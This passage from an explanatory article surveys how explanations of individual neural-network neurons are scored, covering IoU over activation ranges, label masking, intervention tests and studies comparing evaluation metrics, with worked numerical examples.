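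| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With all five ranges, the average IoU is nearly twice that of the top 0.5%. With only the three highest ranges, it is just a quarter higher, and detection accuracy drops from slightly above the traditional score to slightly below it. The gains in activation coverage and explanation coverage also shrink but remain substantial, though wider ranges would produce some gain by themselves.

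La Rosa and colleagues suggest that future work could weight the ranges when averaging. Weighting by number of pixels would make the problem worse, because the lowest range would dominate. It would be simpler to count the ranges that have a non-default label. Based on their percentages, an average neuron has about 3.7 such ranges out of five in ResNet-18 and 3.1 in DenseNet-161. This count measures completeness across ranges without treating "Black OR Blue OR Grey" as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the remaining labels fit well.

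### What an untrained network would correct

La Rosa and colleagues used untrained networks to recognise default labels. The same networks could also provide a baseline for the scores:

1. Take a network of the same design with random weights.
2. For each range of the trained neuron, choose a range in an untrained neuron that covers the same number of pixels.
3. Run the same search on it and record the score of the best formula.
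4. Repeat this for many untrained neurons, and subtract the average from the trained neuron's score.

The ranges must be the same size because the expected overlap depends on size. Running K-means separately on the untrained neuron could produce ranges of a very different size.

This would first remove the advantage of wide ranges and large labels. With the invented sizes above, an IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range would fall to about 0.01. The IoU of 0.216 for "River" in the top 0.5% would fall by only about 0.002, the overlap expected between two unrelated masks of those sizes.

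An untrained baseline would also correct for the inflation that comes from reporting the highest of many scores, because the search on untrained neurons also picks the highest score. Neurons with random weights still respond to image features such as bright areas or edges, so the baseline would also remove overlap that a network gets without training.

No baseline can distinguish an activation range that has no meaning from one whose meaning is missing from the dataset, as with the vertical rails mentioned earlier. La Rosa and colleagues also suggest that neurons may purposely ignore the concepts in their lowest range. If so, the label would be informative, but it would describe what the neuron ignores.

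### What the middle ranges add

In activation ranges above those with default labels, the formulas often become more specific as activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation and report it for layers with a ReLU. Lower ranges match general concepts such as buildings or sky, while higher ranges match more complex objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings.

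They also observe that the lower activations often surround the object that the higher ones detect. This may be partly because enlarging the activation map blurs its borders, giving the pixels around the object intermediate values. Even a neuron that responded only to windmills would then have a middle range covering the sky around them. Comparing the formulas with the original, coarse grid would show how much specialisation remains.

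An experiment with thresholds gives better evidence that the ranges differ in meaning. La Rosa and colleagues explained 100 neurons with ranges of increasing width, from 0.5% to 50% of activations, starting once from the strongest activations and once from the weakest. As the ranges widened, colours became more common in the labels and objects less common, which mask size alone could explain. But width can't explain why ranges starting from the strongest activations led to different kinds of concept than equally wide ranges starting from the weakest.

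Fewer neurons appear to have a single meaning when weaker activations are included. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic, based on the strongest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and required the labels of all ranges to be related, the figure rose to about 85%. For example, the labels of neuron 368 include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a neuron's five formulas can contain up to fifteen concepts, and one unrelated concept is enough to count the neuron as polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgements are subjective. For the remaining 15% or so, the concepts were related across all ranges, which a test of only the top 0.5% of activations could not have shown.

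### Does the network use its weaker activations?

Explaining weak activations matters less if the network ignores them. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by hiding the activations in one range at a time and counting how often the network's prediction changed:

| Hidden activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.90% |
| Range 3 | 12.29% |
| Range 4 | 11.62% |
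| Range 5 (highest) | 13.79% |
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |

They conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. The result does show that activations below the top 0.5% matter, because hiding any of the four lower ranges also changes around a tenth of the predictions.

The design of ResNet-18 makes this plausible. Before its final classification step, the network averages each neuron's activation map into one number. Many weak activations can therefore matter as much as a few strong ones. For example, forty cells with an activation of 0.5 contribute as much to the average as four cells with an activation of 5.

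Individual activations may differ in importance even though the percentages are similar. If the lowest range covers about a third of the pixels, as its detection accuracy suggests, hiding it removes far more activations than hiding the top 0.5%, yet it changes fewer predictions. A fairer comparison would hide the same number of activations in each range, or remove the same total amount of activation. Hiding randomly chosen activations would also show how many predictions change simply because activations were removed, since removing a whole range gives the network values that did not occur in training.

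The test also doesn't record whether the original prediction was correct, so a changed prediction may not be a worse one. It doesn't test the formulas either, because it hides activations according to their strength, regardless of what the image shows at those positions. Hiding the lowest range changes 9.7% of predictions, even though 93% of the labels there are default labels. The network can therefore depend on activations for which the method has found no meaningful explanation.

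## What does label masking add to overlap scores?

Label masking tests whether the region a label describes is enough to make the neuron fire, which overlap scores can't show. For example, a neuron that responds to sky can overlap with aeroplanes because many photographs show aeroplanes in the air.

La Rosa and colleagues point out that pixel-level concept masks reduce this problem because they separate the plane from the rest of the photograph. But in a late layer, each cell of the activation map depends on a large part of the image, so a high value at the plane's position may come from the sky around it. Enlarging the map also spreads activity from the sky onto the plane.

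The sizes of the masks can then lead the search to the wrong label. Suppose a neuron responds to open sky, most strongly to the kind found in photographs of planes. Its activation mask has 50,000 pixels, of which 40,000 show sky and 10,000 show planes. If the dataset has 1,000,000 pixels of sky and 30,000 of planes, "sky" has an IoU of 40,000 / 1,010,000 = 0.040 and "aeroplane" has an IoU of 10,000 / 70,000 = 0.143, so a search that maximises IoU would choose "aeroplane".

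### How label masking works

La Rosa and colleagues introduced label masking in 2023. It changes the image and measures how the neuron reacts:

1. Run the network on an image and mark the positions where the neuron's activation lies in the chosen range.
2. Hide everything in the image outside the label's region.
3. Run the network again on this masked image.
4. Compare the old and new activations at the marked positions, using cosine similarity.
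5. Do this for every image in which the neuron fires in the range, and average the results.

As a formula:

LabMask(L) = Σₓ cos( M(x) · A(θ(x, L)), M(x) · A(x) ) / images where the neuron fires in the activation range

A(x) is the neuron's enlarged activation map for image x, and θ(x, L) is the image with only the label's region visible. Multiplying by the activation mask M(x) sets every position outside that mask to zero. The mask comes from the original image, so new activity outside it doesn't count when only the label's region is visible.

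Cosine similarity multiplies the old and new values at each position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 1 if the new values are proportional to the old ones, and 0 if no position is active both times.

Here is an invented example for the label "river", with three marked positions in each of three images:

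| Image | Activations before | Activations after | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 0, 3 | 22 / (6 × 5) = 0.73 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 18 / (6 × 3) = 1 |
| 3 (no river) | 4, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined, counted as 0 |

In image 1, the neuron stops firing at one position, perhaps because it was responding to a bridge. Image 3 contains no river, so masking hides the whole image. The label masking score is (0.73 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.58.

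### The results from 2023

La Rosa and colleagues measured label masking for the top 0.5% of activations in several networks. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between neurons:

| Network | Single concepts | Formulas of up to three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 0.57 ± 0.22 |
| AlexNet | 0.27 ± 0.21 | 0.23 ± 0.18 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.42 ± 0.25 |
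| ResNet-18, probed with Pascal | 0.28 ± 0.17 | 0.26 ± 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 0.37 ± 0.24 | 0.32 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.39 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.18 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted mainly by object, and VGG-16 is another older image classifier. The other networks had learned to recognise scenes.

Single concepts score higher in five of the six tests, although formulas have higher IoU in all six. The differences are small compared with the spread between neurons. Every test except the one in the first row used 50 neurons, which gives each average a margin of error of about ±0.04 to ±0.07. Comparing the two labels neuron by neuron would be more precise.

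Many of ResNet-18's single concepts are scene labels, which probably explains part of their advantage. Masking with a scene label hides nothing, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1 whatever the neuron responds to. With Pascal, which has no scene labels, single concepts in the same network averaged only 0.28, though Pascal's photographs are also different.

### What the cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity does not change when a neuron's activation falls by the same proportion at every position. In image 2 of the example, the neuron loses half of its activation everywhere but still scores 1. This can defeat the purpose of the test. If hiding the sky reduced a sky neuron's activation to a tenth everywhere on the plane, "aeroplane" would still score 1.

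La Rosa and colleagues also define a strength-sensitive version, absolute label masking. It subtracts the neuron's original activation inside the label's region from its total activation on the masked images, so a result near zero indicates a strong link. They set it aside because it isn't normalised, and neurons differ in the size of their activations, which makes the scores hard to compare or average. In preliminary experiments, the averages were similar across explanation methods and varied widely between neurons. As printed, the formula also subtracts one total over the dataset from another, so an increase in some images could cancel a decrease in others.

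Reporting the share of the original activation that remains at the marked positions would show the drop that the cosine does not reflect. This share is 7 / 10 = 0.70 for image 1 and 5 / 10 = 0.50 for image 2, and it does not depend on the scale of the neuron's activations.

The cosine also understates the loss when activation disappears from some positions. Suppose all the original values are equal, and a share p of them stays the same while the rest drop to zero. The cosine is then √p, so a neuron that keeps a quarter of its active positions scores 0.50. In this simple case, ResNet-18's average of 0.57 for formulas would mean that only about a third of the positions stay active.

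Images without the label raise another difficulty. ResNet-18's average scores for single concepts are 0.14 for explanation coverage, 0.58 for sample coverage and 0.62 for label masking. For every 100 images in which a neuron with these scores fires, its activation overlaps the label in 14, and the label appears in 14 / 0.58 ≈ 24 images in total. Masking therefore hides at least 76 of the 100 images completely. Even if the other 24 all had a cosine of 1, the hidden images would need an average cosine of (62 − 24) / 76 = 0.50 to produce the label masking score of 0.62.

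A score of 0.62 is high for images with nothing visible. It could arise because a network can produce weak activations even for a blank image, and the cosine ignores how weak they are. Or the published averages may leave out images without the label, contrary to the formula. La Rosa and colleagues report no baseline, such as the score for a random region of the same size, so it is hard to say whether 0.62 is good.

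### Large labels and default labels

A label that covers most of an image leaves most of the input unchanged, so even an uninformative label can score well. The scores for the five activation ranges show this in ResNet-18, but DenseNet-161 has a different pattern:

| Activation range | ResNet-18: default labels | ResNet-18: label masking | DenseNet-161: default labels | DenseNet-161: label masking |
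|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.64 | 5% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.68 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.62 | 95% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.53 | 30% | 0.57 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.58 | 5% | 0.56 |

In ResNet-18, the default labels of the lowest range score higher than the specific labels of the highest range. In DenseNet-161, 95% of the labels in the middle range are default labels. Label masking is lowest in that range, while IoU and the other four scores are at or near their highest. In this network, label masking therefore reveals a problem that the overlap scores do not.

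The difference may come from DenseNet-161's negative activations. ResNet-18 has none, so even unrelated activation patterns have a positive cosine if they share some active positions. In DenseNet-161's middle range, a small change to the image can reverse the signs of activations close to zero and lower the cosine. The low score may therefore be due to weak activations being easy to disturb rather than to a wrong label.

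### Is the region necessary as well as sufficient?

Label masking asks whether the label's region is sufficient to reproduce the activation. It doesn't ask whether the region is necessary. The reverse test would hide only the label's region and keep the rest of the image. The expected results for four kinds of neuron with the label "aeroplane" are:

| What makes the neuron fire | Only the plane is visible | Only the plane is hidden |
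|---|---|---|
| A plane | Activation remains | Activation disappears |
| Sky | Activation disappears | Activation remains |
| A plane and sky together | Activation disappears | Activation disappears |
| Either a plane or sky | Activation remains | Activation remains |

Label masking alone can't distinguish a sky neuron from one that needs a plane and sky together, or a plane neuron from one that responds equally well to sky. Adding the reverse test would distinguish all four kinds of neuron.

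Hiding one concept at a time would also help with formulas that contain OR. If hiding every fountain leaves the activation of a "river OR fountain" neuron unchanged in images with fountains, that activation doesn't depend on the fountains. For "water AND NOT blue", masking hides blue water together with everything else outside the label, so it can't show whether blue prevents the neuron from firing. Recolouring visible water would test that more directly.

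Both tests use images unlike those the network saw in training. A plane cut out of its background has artificial edges, and the neuron may respond to them. Hiding the plane leaves a plane-shaped hole, whose outline may still activate a plane neuron. The result can also depend on whether black, grey or a blur replaces the hidden pixels, and the 2023 paper does not specify which was used. A more natural test would place the plane in front of a different background, such as a field.

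Label masking also takes more computation than overlap scores, which can reuse the activations from a single run over the dataset. If a neuron fires in a tenth of ADE20K's 22,210 images, testing one label takes about 2,200 additional runs of the network. An ordinary beam search scores roughly 54,000 formulas, and testing all of them this way would take about 120 million runs per neuron. Label masking is therefore impractical for choosing formulas, but it can still serve as an independent check on them.

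La Rosa and Gilpin's 2025 paper on open-vocabulary explanations dropped label masking and kept the other five scores from 2023. They chose scores that earlier work had used for activation ranges and that allow a pixel-level comparison of concept masks from different sources. Label masking meets the first condition but is less suited to the second, because it depends on the network's response to a cut-out image as well as on the masks.

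### Changing the neuron instead of the image

Even if a neuron responds only to planes, the network may not use it to recognise them. Label masking can't show whether it does, because it changes the input and measures the neuron's activation. The tests that Oikarinen and colleagues devised for evaluation scores have the same limit, since they concern only how inputs determine a neuron's activation. To find out what the network does with a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and measure the network's output.

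Huang and colleagues tested explanations in 2023 by copying activations from one input to another. For example, they record a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with that neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of input pairs for which the output changes as the explanation predicts.

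They applied the test to groups of neurons that GPT-4 had described with concepts such as numbers, verbs or locations. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept's words in the test inputs. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

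This last result is encouraging for overlap scores because it suggests that a close match between activations and a concept can help identify neurons the model uses. But that fifth still contains hundreds of neurons, and compositional explanations describe single neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as predicted.

Later work tests descriptions against a neuron's effect on the text a model writes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) study neurons and learned directions in the activations of language models, and call both features. To test a description, they amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeat this with two other features chosen at random. A second language model chooses which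 of the three sets of texts fits the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

They also tested the input side by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature usually did better on this test, while those based on the words it promotes usually did better on the output test. Combining the sources gave the best results overall. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

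Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. They put its success rate at 45 to 50% for features in the layers where language-model neurons are usually studied, compared with 33% for guessing.

Each kind of test answers a different question:

| Test | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap scores | Nothing | Does the neuron fire where the label is true? |
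| Label masking | Hides everything except the label | Is the label's region enough to make the neuron fire? |
| Reverse masking | Hides only the label | Does the neuron need the label's region? |
| Copying activations (Huang and colleagues) | Replaces the neuron's activation | Does the model use the neuron to carry the concept? |
| Amplification (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Increases the neuron's activation | Does the description fit what the neuron promotes in the output? |

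A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple property of the input explains when it is active. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the same study found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score. A neuron can therefore have a low IoU and still have a clear role in the network.

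Compositional explanations need an intervention that targets one activation range, because each formula describes one range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, in language models, suppressing only the range linked to a concept damaged other concepts less than suppressing whole neurons. For an image network, researchers could suppress the range labelled "river" and count the changed predictions separately for images with and without rivers. La Rosa and colleagues hid single ranges but counted changed predictions for all images together.

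## Which metrics recognise an explanation known to be correct?

If we already know the right explanation of a neuron, we can check whether a score ranks it above wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to compare 18 scores. Their pet neuron, described earlier, is the simplest case. IoU ranks "pet" first, but recall (the counterpart of activation coverage) is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision (the counterpart of detection accuracy) is the same for "pet" and "dog".

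To compare the scores fairly, they reduce every evaluation to two lists: the neuron's activation on each input, and whether the concept is present in that input. A score is a rule that turns the two lists into a number. Evaluations from 19 earlier studies fit this description, including those that rely on human raters. Label masking would not, because it needs new activations from altered images.

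### Deleting correct labels and adding wrong ones

With the activations held fixed, Oikarinen and colleagues damage the list of concept labels in two ways:

- The missing labels test deletes each correct label with a probability of one half. The concept becomes too specific, like "dog" for the pet neuron.
- The extra labels test adds wrong labels to randomly chosen inputs until about twice as many inputs have the label. The concept becomes too general, like "animal".

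A good score should fall in both cases. Each test measures the share of neurons for which the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Applying the same changes to the pixels of "river" in the worked example gives these scores:

| Labels for "river" | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.216 |
| Half of them deleted | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.129 |
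| As many wrong ones added | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.142 |

Deleting labels at random removes active and inactive pixels in the same proportion, so IoU falls but detection accuracy stays at 0.40. Adding labels also lowers IoU, but it can't lower activation coverage, just as adding a concept with OR can't.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in eight settings. Four used the final or a late hidden layer of image classifiers, two used models trained to recognise features of birds such as wing colour, and two used the output neurons of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. These are the average results:

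| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% |

Random deletion moves precision slightly up or down by chance, so precision falls about half the time. Its figure of 45.73% therefore doesn't mean that it works for nearly half of the neurons. In one setting, averaging over 100 random deletions instead of using a single one lowered the figure for precision from 47% to 39% and raised the figure for recall from 97% to 100%.

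A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests and in simulations with ideal neurons. The five scores that pass are IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Changing the smallest fall that counts, set at 0.001, or the number of labels deleted or added made little difference to which scores passed.

### An exception for IoU

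When labels were missing, IoU fell for an average of 93.62% of neurons across the eight settings, but for only 56.77% in the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. In the other seven settings, the figure was at least 95%. Correlation fell for 99.14% of the same ResNet-18 neurons.

The likely cause is a label much larger than the set of active inputs. In the earlier notation, IoU is I / (|M| + E), where E is the part of the label that is inactive. Deleting half of the label at random changes this to

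I / (2|M| + E)

If E is much larger than |M|, the two values are almost equal. For "river OR lake OR sea", which is six times as large as the activation mask, deleting half the label lowers IoU only from 0.129 to 0.111. With an even larger label, IoU behaves almost like detection accuracy, and whether it rises or falls is random. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the activation threshold separately for each score, and a strict threshold for this layer would produce this situation. The same problem could affect scene labels in compositional explanations.

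### Why rare concepts make scores fail

Most of the failing scores work well for common concepts but not for rare ones. Oikarinen and colleagues show this by simulating ideal neurons, which are active exactly where the concept is present, and varying the concept's frequency from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

Ordinary accuracy is the clearest case. Suppose a concept is present in a share γ of the inputs. Deleting half of its labels causes errors on γ/2 of the inputs, and doubling the labels causes errors on γ of them. Accuracy falls by exactly these amounts:

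| Share of inputs with the concept | Fall in accuracy, labels missing | Fall in accuracy, labels added | Fall in IoU, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Each ImageNet class is present in 0.1% of the inputs, so removing half of its labels would hardly change accuracy. Unlike accuracy, IoU ignores the inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, so the resulting drop in IoU doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

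The bird experiments support this explanation. They included only concepts found in at least 5% of the photographs, and more scores passed there than elsewhere. Pixel-level explanations deal with much rarer activations, because the traditional threshold makes every neuron active on 0.5% of pixels.

Rare concepts also cause problems for a common way of reducing the number of labels needed. Some studies of language models calculate correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly and half are chosen at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, correlation fell for only 60.26% of neurons on a sample with 25 inputs of each kind, compared with 99.92% on the full data. If the concept is rare, hardly any of the 25 random inputs receive a wrong label, so the sample contains little evidence that the explanation is too general.

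### Ranking explanations for neurons with a known concept

The label tests compare a concept with damaged copies of itself. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the concept with real alternatives, using neurons whose meaning follows from their training, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier. This gave them ten settings in which every neuron had a known correct concept.

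They calculated each score for every possible pair of neuron and concept, and ranked the pairs from highest to lowest. They then graded the ranking by its own AUPRC. Roughly, this means going down the ranking, calculating at each correct pair what share of the pairs so far are correct, and averaging those shares. For example, if the only three correct pairs are in first, second and fifth place, the result is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. A perfect ranking gets 1. For the 365 output neurons of ResNet-18, only 365 of 133,225 pairs are correct, so a random ranking would get about 0.003.

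The table gives the average over the ten settings and the results for two of them, which use the same image classifier:

| Score | Average of ten settings | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Classes plus 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 | 0.9998 | 0.9037 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Precision | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
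| Accuracy | 0.7215 | 0.9989 | 0.7858 |
| Recall | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |

With the ImageNet classes alone, IoU, precision, accuracy and recall perform equally well. We would expect this if every class has the same number of images and every neuron counts as active on the same number of images. All four scores then depend only on the overlap, so they produce the same ranking.

Adding broader categories changes the label sizes, and recall's score for recognising the correct explanation falls from 0.9989 to 0.0832. As in the pet example, a real neuron for one breed of dog now has several labels with near-perfect recall, such as "dog" and "animal", and most of them are wrong.

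Precision does surprisingly well, averaging only 0.01 below IoU. It beats IoU in three of the ten settings, ties in two and loses in five. However, the experiment favours precision because few of the candidate labels are too specific. A compositional search can build such labels easily by adding AND or AND NOT, and some concepts in its dataset cover very few pixels.

So neither detection accuracy nor activation coverage can replace IoU on its own, but together they cover both errors. Oikarinen and colleagues also combined other scores the way F1 combines precision and recall. Combining a score that passed the missing labels test with one that passed the extra labels test usually produced a score that passed both. When two scores failed the same test, their combination failed it too.

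### What correlation adds

Correlation differs from IoU in using the strength of each activation instead of a cut-off between active and inactive. When a label is simply present or absent, the correlation is

ρ = (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) × √(γ(1 − γ)) / σ

Here γ is again the share of inputs with the concept, and σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations.

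Suppose a neuron's activations on ten images are 9, 8, 3, 2 and six zeros. Label X is true of the images with 9 and 8, and label Y of those with 3 and 2. If every activation above 1 counts as active, each label covers two of the four active images and has an IoU of 0.50. The correlation with the neuron's activations is 0.95 for X and 0.05 for Y. A threshold of 5 would also separate the labels by IoU, but it could be far too high for another neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that scores that use activation strength do better because thresholding discards information and no single threshold suits all neurons.

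Some studies use just the difference between the two means in the formula, but this score averaged only 0.6952 in the ranking experiment. Deleting half of the labels at random barely changes the difference, because the images that keep the label have about the same mean activation as before. The correlation does fall, because it also includes the square root, which shrinks by about 29% for a rare concept when half the labels are deleted.

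Cosine similarity has a different weakness because it depends on a neuron's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one of the bird models, cosine similarity's result in the ranking experiment fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other score changed. They recommend correlation instead, because the next layer can cancel out a neuron's average activation, so the average has no meaning of its own.

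Correlation would also help with the default labels of weak activation ranges. The three unrelated colours in the earlier example reach an IoU of 0.26 by chance, but their expected correlation with the activation mask is zero, because the formula compares activity inside the label with activity outside it. For the three water labels in the worked example, the correlation between activation mask and label mask is 0.35 for "river", 0.38 for "river OR fountain" and 0.32 for "river OR lake OR sea". IoU gives the same order, so the choice of score matters much less for the top 0.5%. Using the original activations instead of the mask could change the order.

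### What the tests leave open

Passing both label tests is necessary for a good score, but Oikarinen and colleagues stress that it is not sufficient. They are also cautious about the ranking experiment because most of its neurons are in a final layer, and hidden neurons may behave differently. For the two hidden layers in the label tests, nobody knows the correct concept, so they took the class with the highest IoU to be correct. This favours IoU, so its results there (100% and 99.79%) are weak evidence of how well it recognises a correct explanation.

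A more serious limit for compositional explanations is that the tests change labels at random. Real mistakes are rarely random, because a search adds concepts that are related to the neuron in some way. An extra concept only has to reach a low threshold to raise IoU, but randomly added labels fall far below it. IoU can therefore pass the extra labels test easily and still reward a formula for adding a related concept such as riverbank.

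Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether random changes are realistic. For one image classifier, they replaced the correct class with the smallest broader category that contains it, or replaced a broader category with its largest subclass. The results for recall, precision and IoU were close to those with random changes. With real subclasses, IoU fell for 91.58% of neurons, compared with 96.84% with random ones. But choosing a subclass or a broader category is still a simple mistake about a known concept, unlike the odd mixtures that a search can assemble from a thousand concepts.

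The tests did not cover formula length either. Oikarinen and colleagues treat "water OR river" as a single concept, so their framework can grade a formula but doesn't compare shorter and longer versions of it. Their experiments also label whole images or individual words, not pixels, so a metric that passes the tests may still be sensitive to blurred borders or to the size of a scene label.

### Judging neurons by more than their strongest inputs

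Human raters usually see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so their ratings measure only recall. Showing them the other inputs too would fix this, but labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a cheaper way to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and human judgements.

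Raters' mistakes are as big a problem as the cost. In the study, raters on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform were wrong about 23% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the error rate at 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts, while the final version used ten.

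The method has two parts:

1. It chooses images that are likely to affect the correlation. SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, predicts where the concept appears. The method then favours images where this prediction and the neuron's activation are both far from their averages. Each rating receives a weight that corrects for the uneven selection.
2. It weighs the ratings against how likely the concept was to begin with. Suppose this probability is 5% and raters are wrong 23% of the time. If two of three raters see the concept, the chance that it is really there is only 15%. A majority vote would have accepted it.

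Together, the two parts cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs roughly fortyfold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers, with five explanation methods, 180 images per pair and three raters per image.

Linear Explanations came first in both networks. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", but here it could use only one concept. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes its success to a design that, unlike those of the other methods, aims to fit the whole range of activations. Two recent methods that use a language model to describe the strongest inputs did no better than simpler ones. Their descriptions were often too specific and varied more in quality. A description can fit details that the strongest inputs happen to share but miss most of what activates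 the neuron.

The comparison may somewhat favour Linear Explanations, because it learned its labels from SigLIP, which also supplied the starting probabilities for interpreting the ratings. With a simple majority vote instead, Linear Explanations still had the highest average in both networks, but by a smaller margin.

The best average correlation was only about 0.2. At that level, a single phrase accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

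The study also graded more methods with SigLIP's labels alone, including the two that maximise IoU:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, one concept | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Compositional explanations, three concepts | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |

Using three concepts raises the correlation only slightly over using one, although the search can combine them in any way. Correlation can also fall as explanations get longer, unlike IoU when the search maximises it. In the vision transformer, INVERT, which builds formulas from class labels, averaged a correlation of 0.134 with one concept and 0.110 with three.

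These figures don't show that compositional explanations are wrong about where their neurons fire. The formulas describe the strongest activations pixel by pixel, but the study graded them on all activations, image by image. The concepts in the formulas also come from Broden, which may have too few of the animals and objects that ImageNet classifiers learn to recognise.
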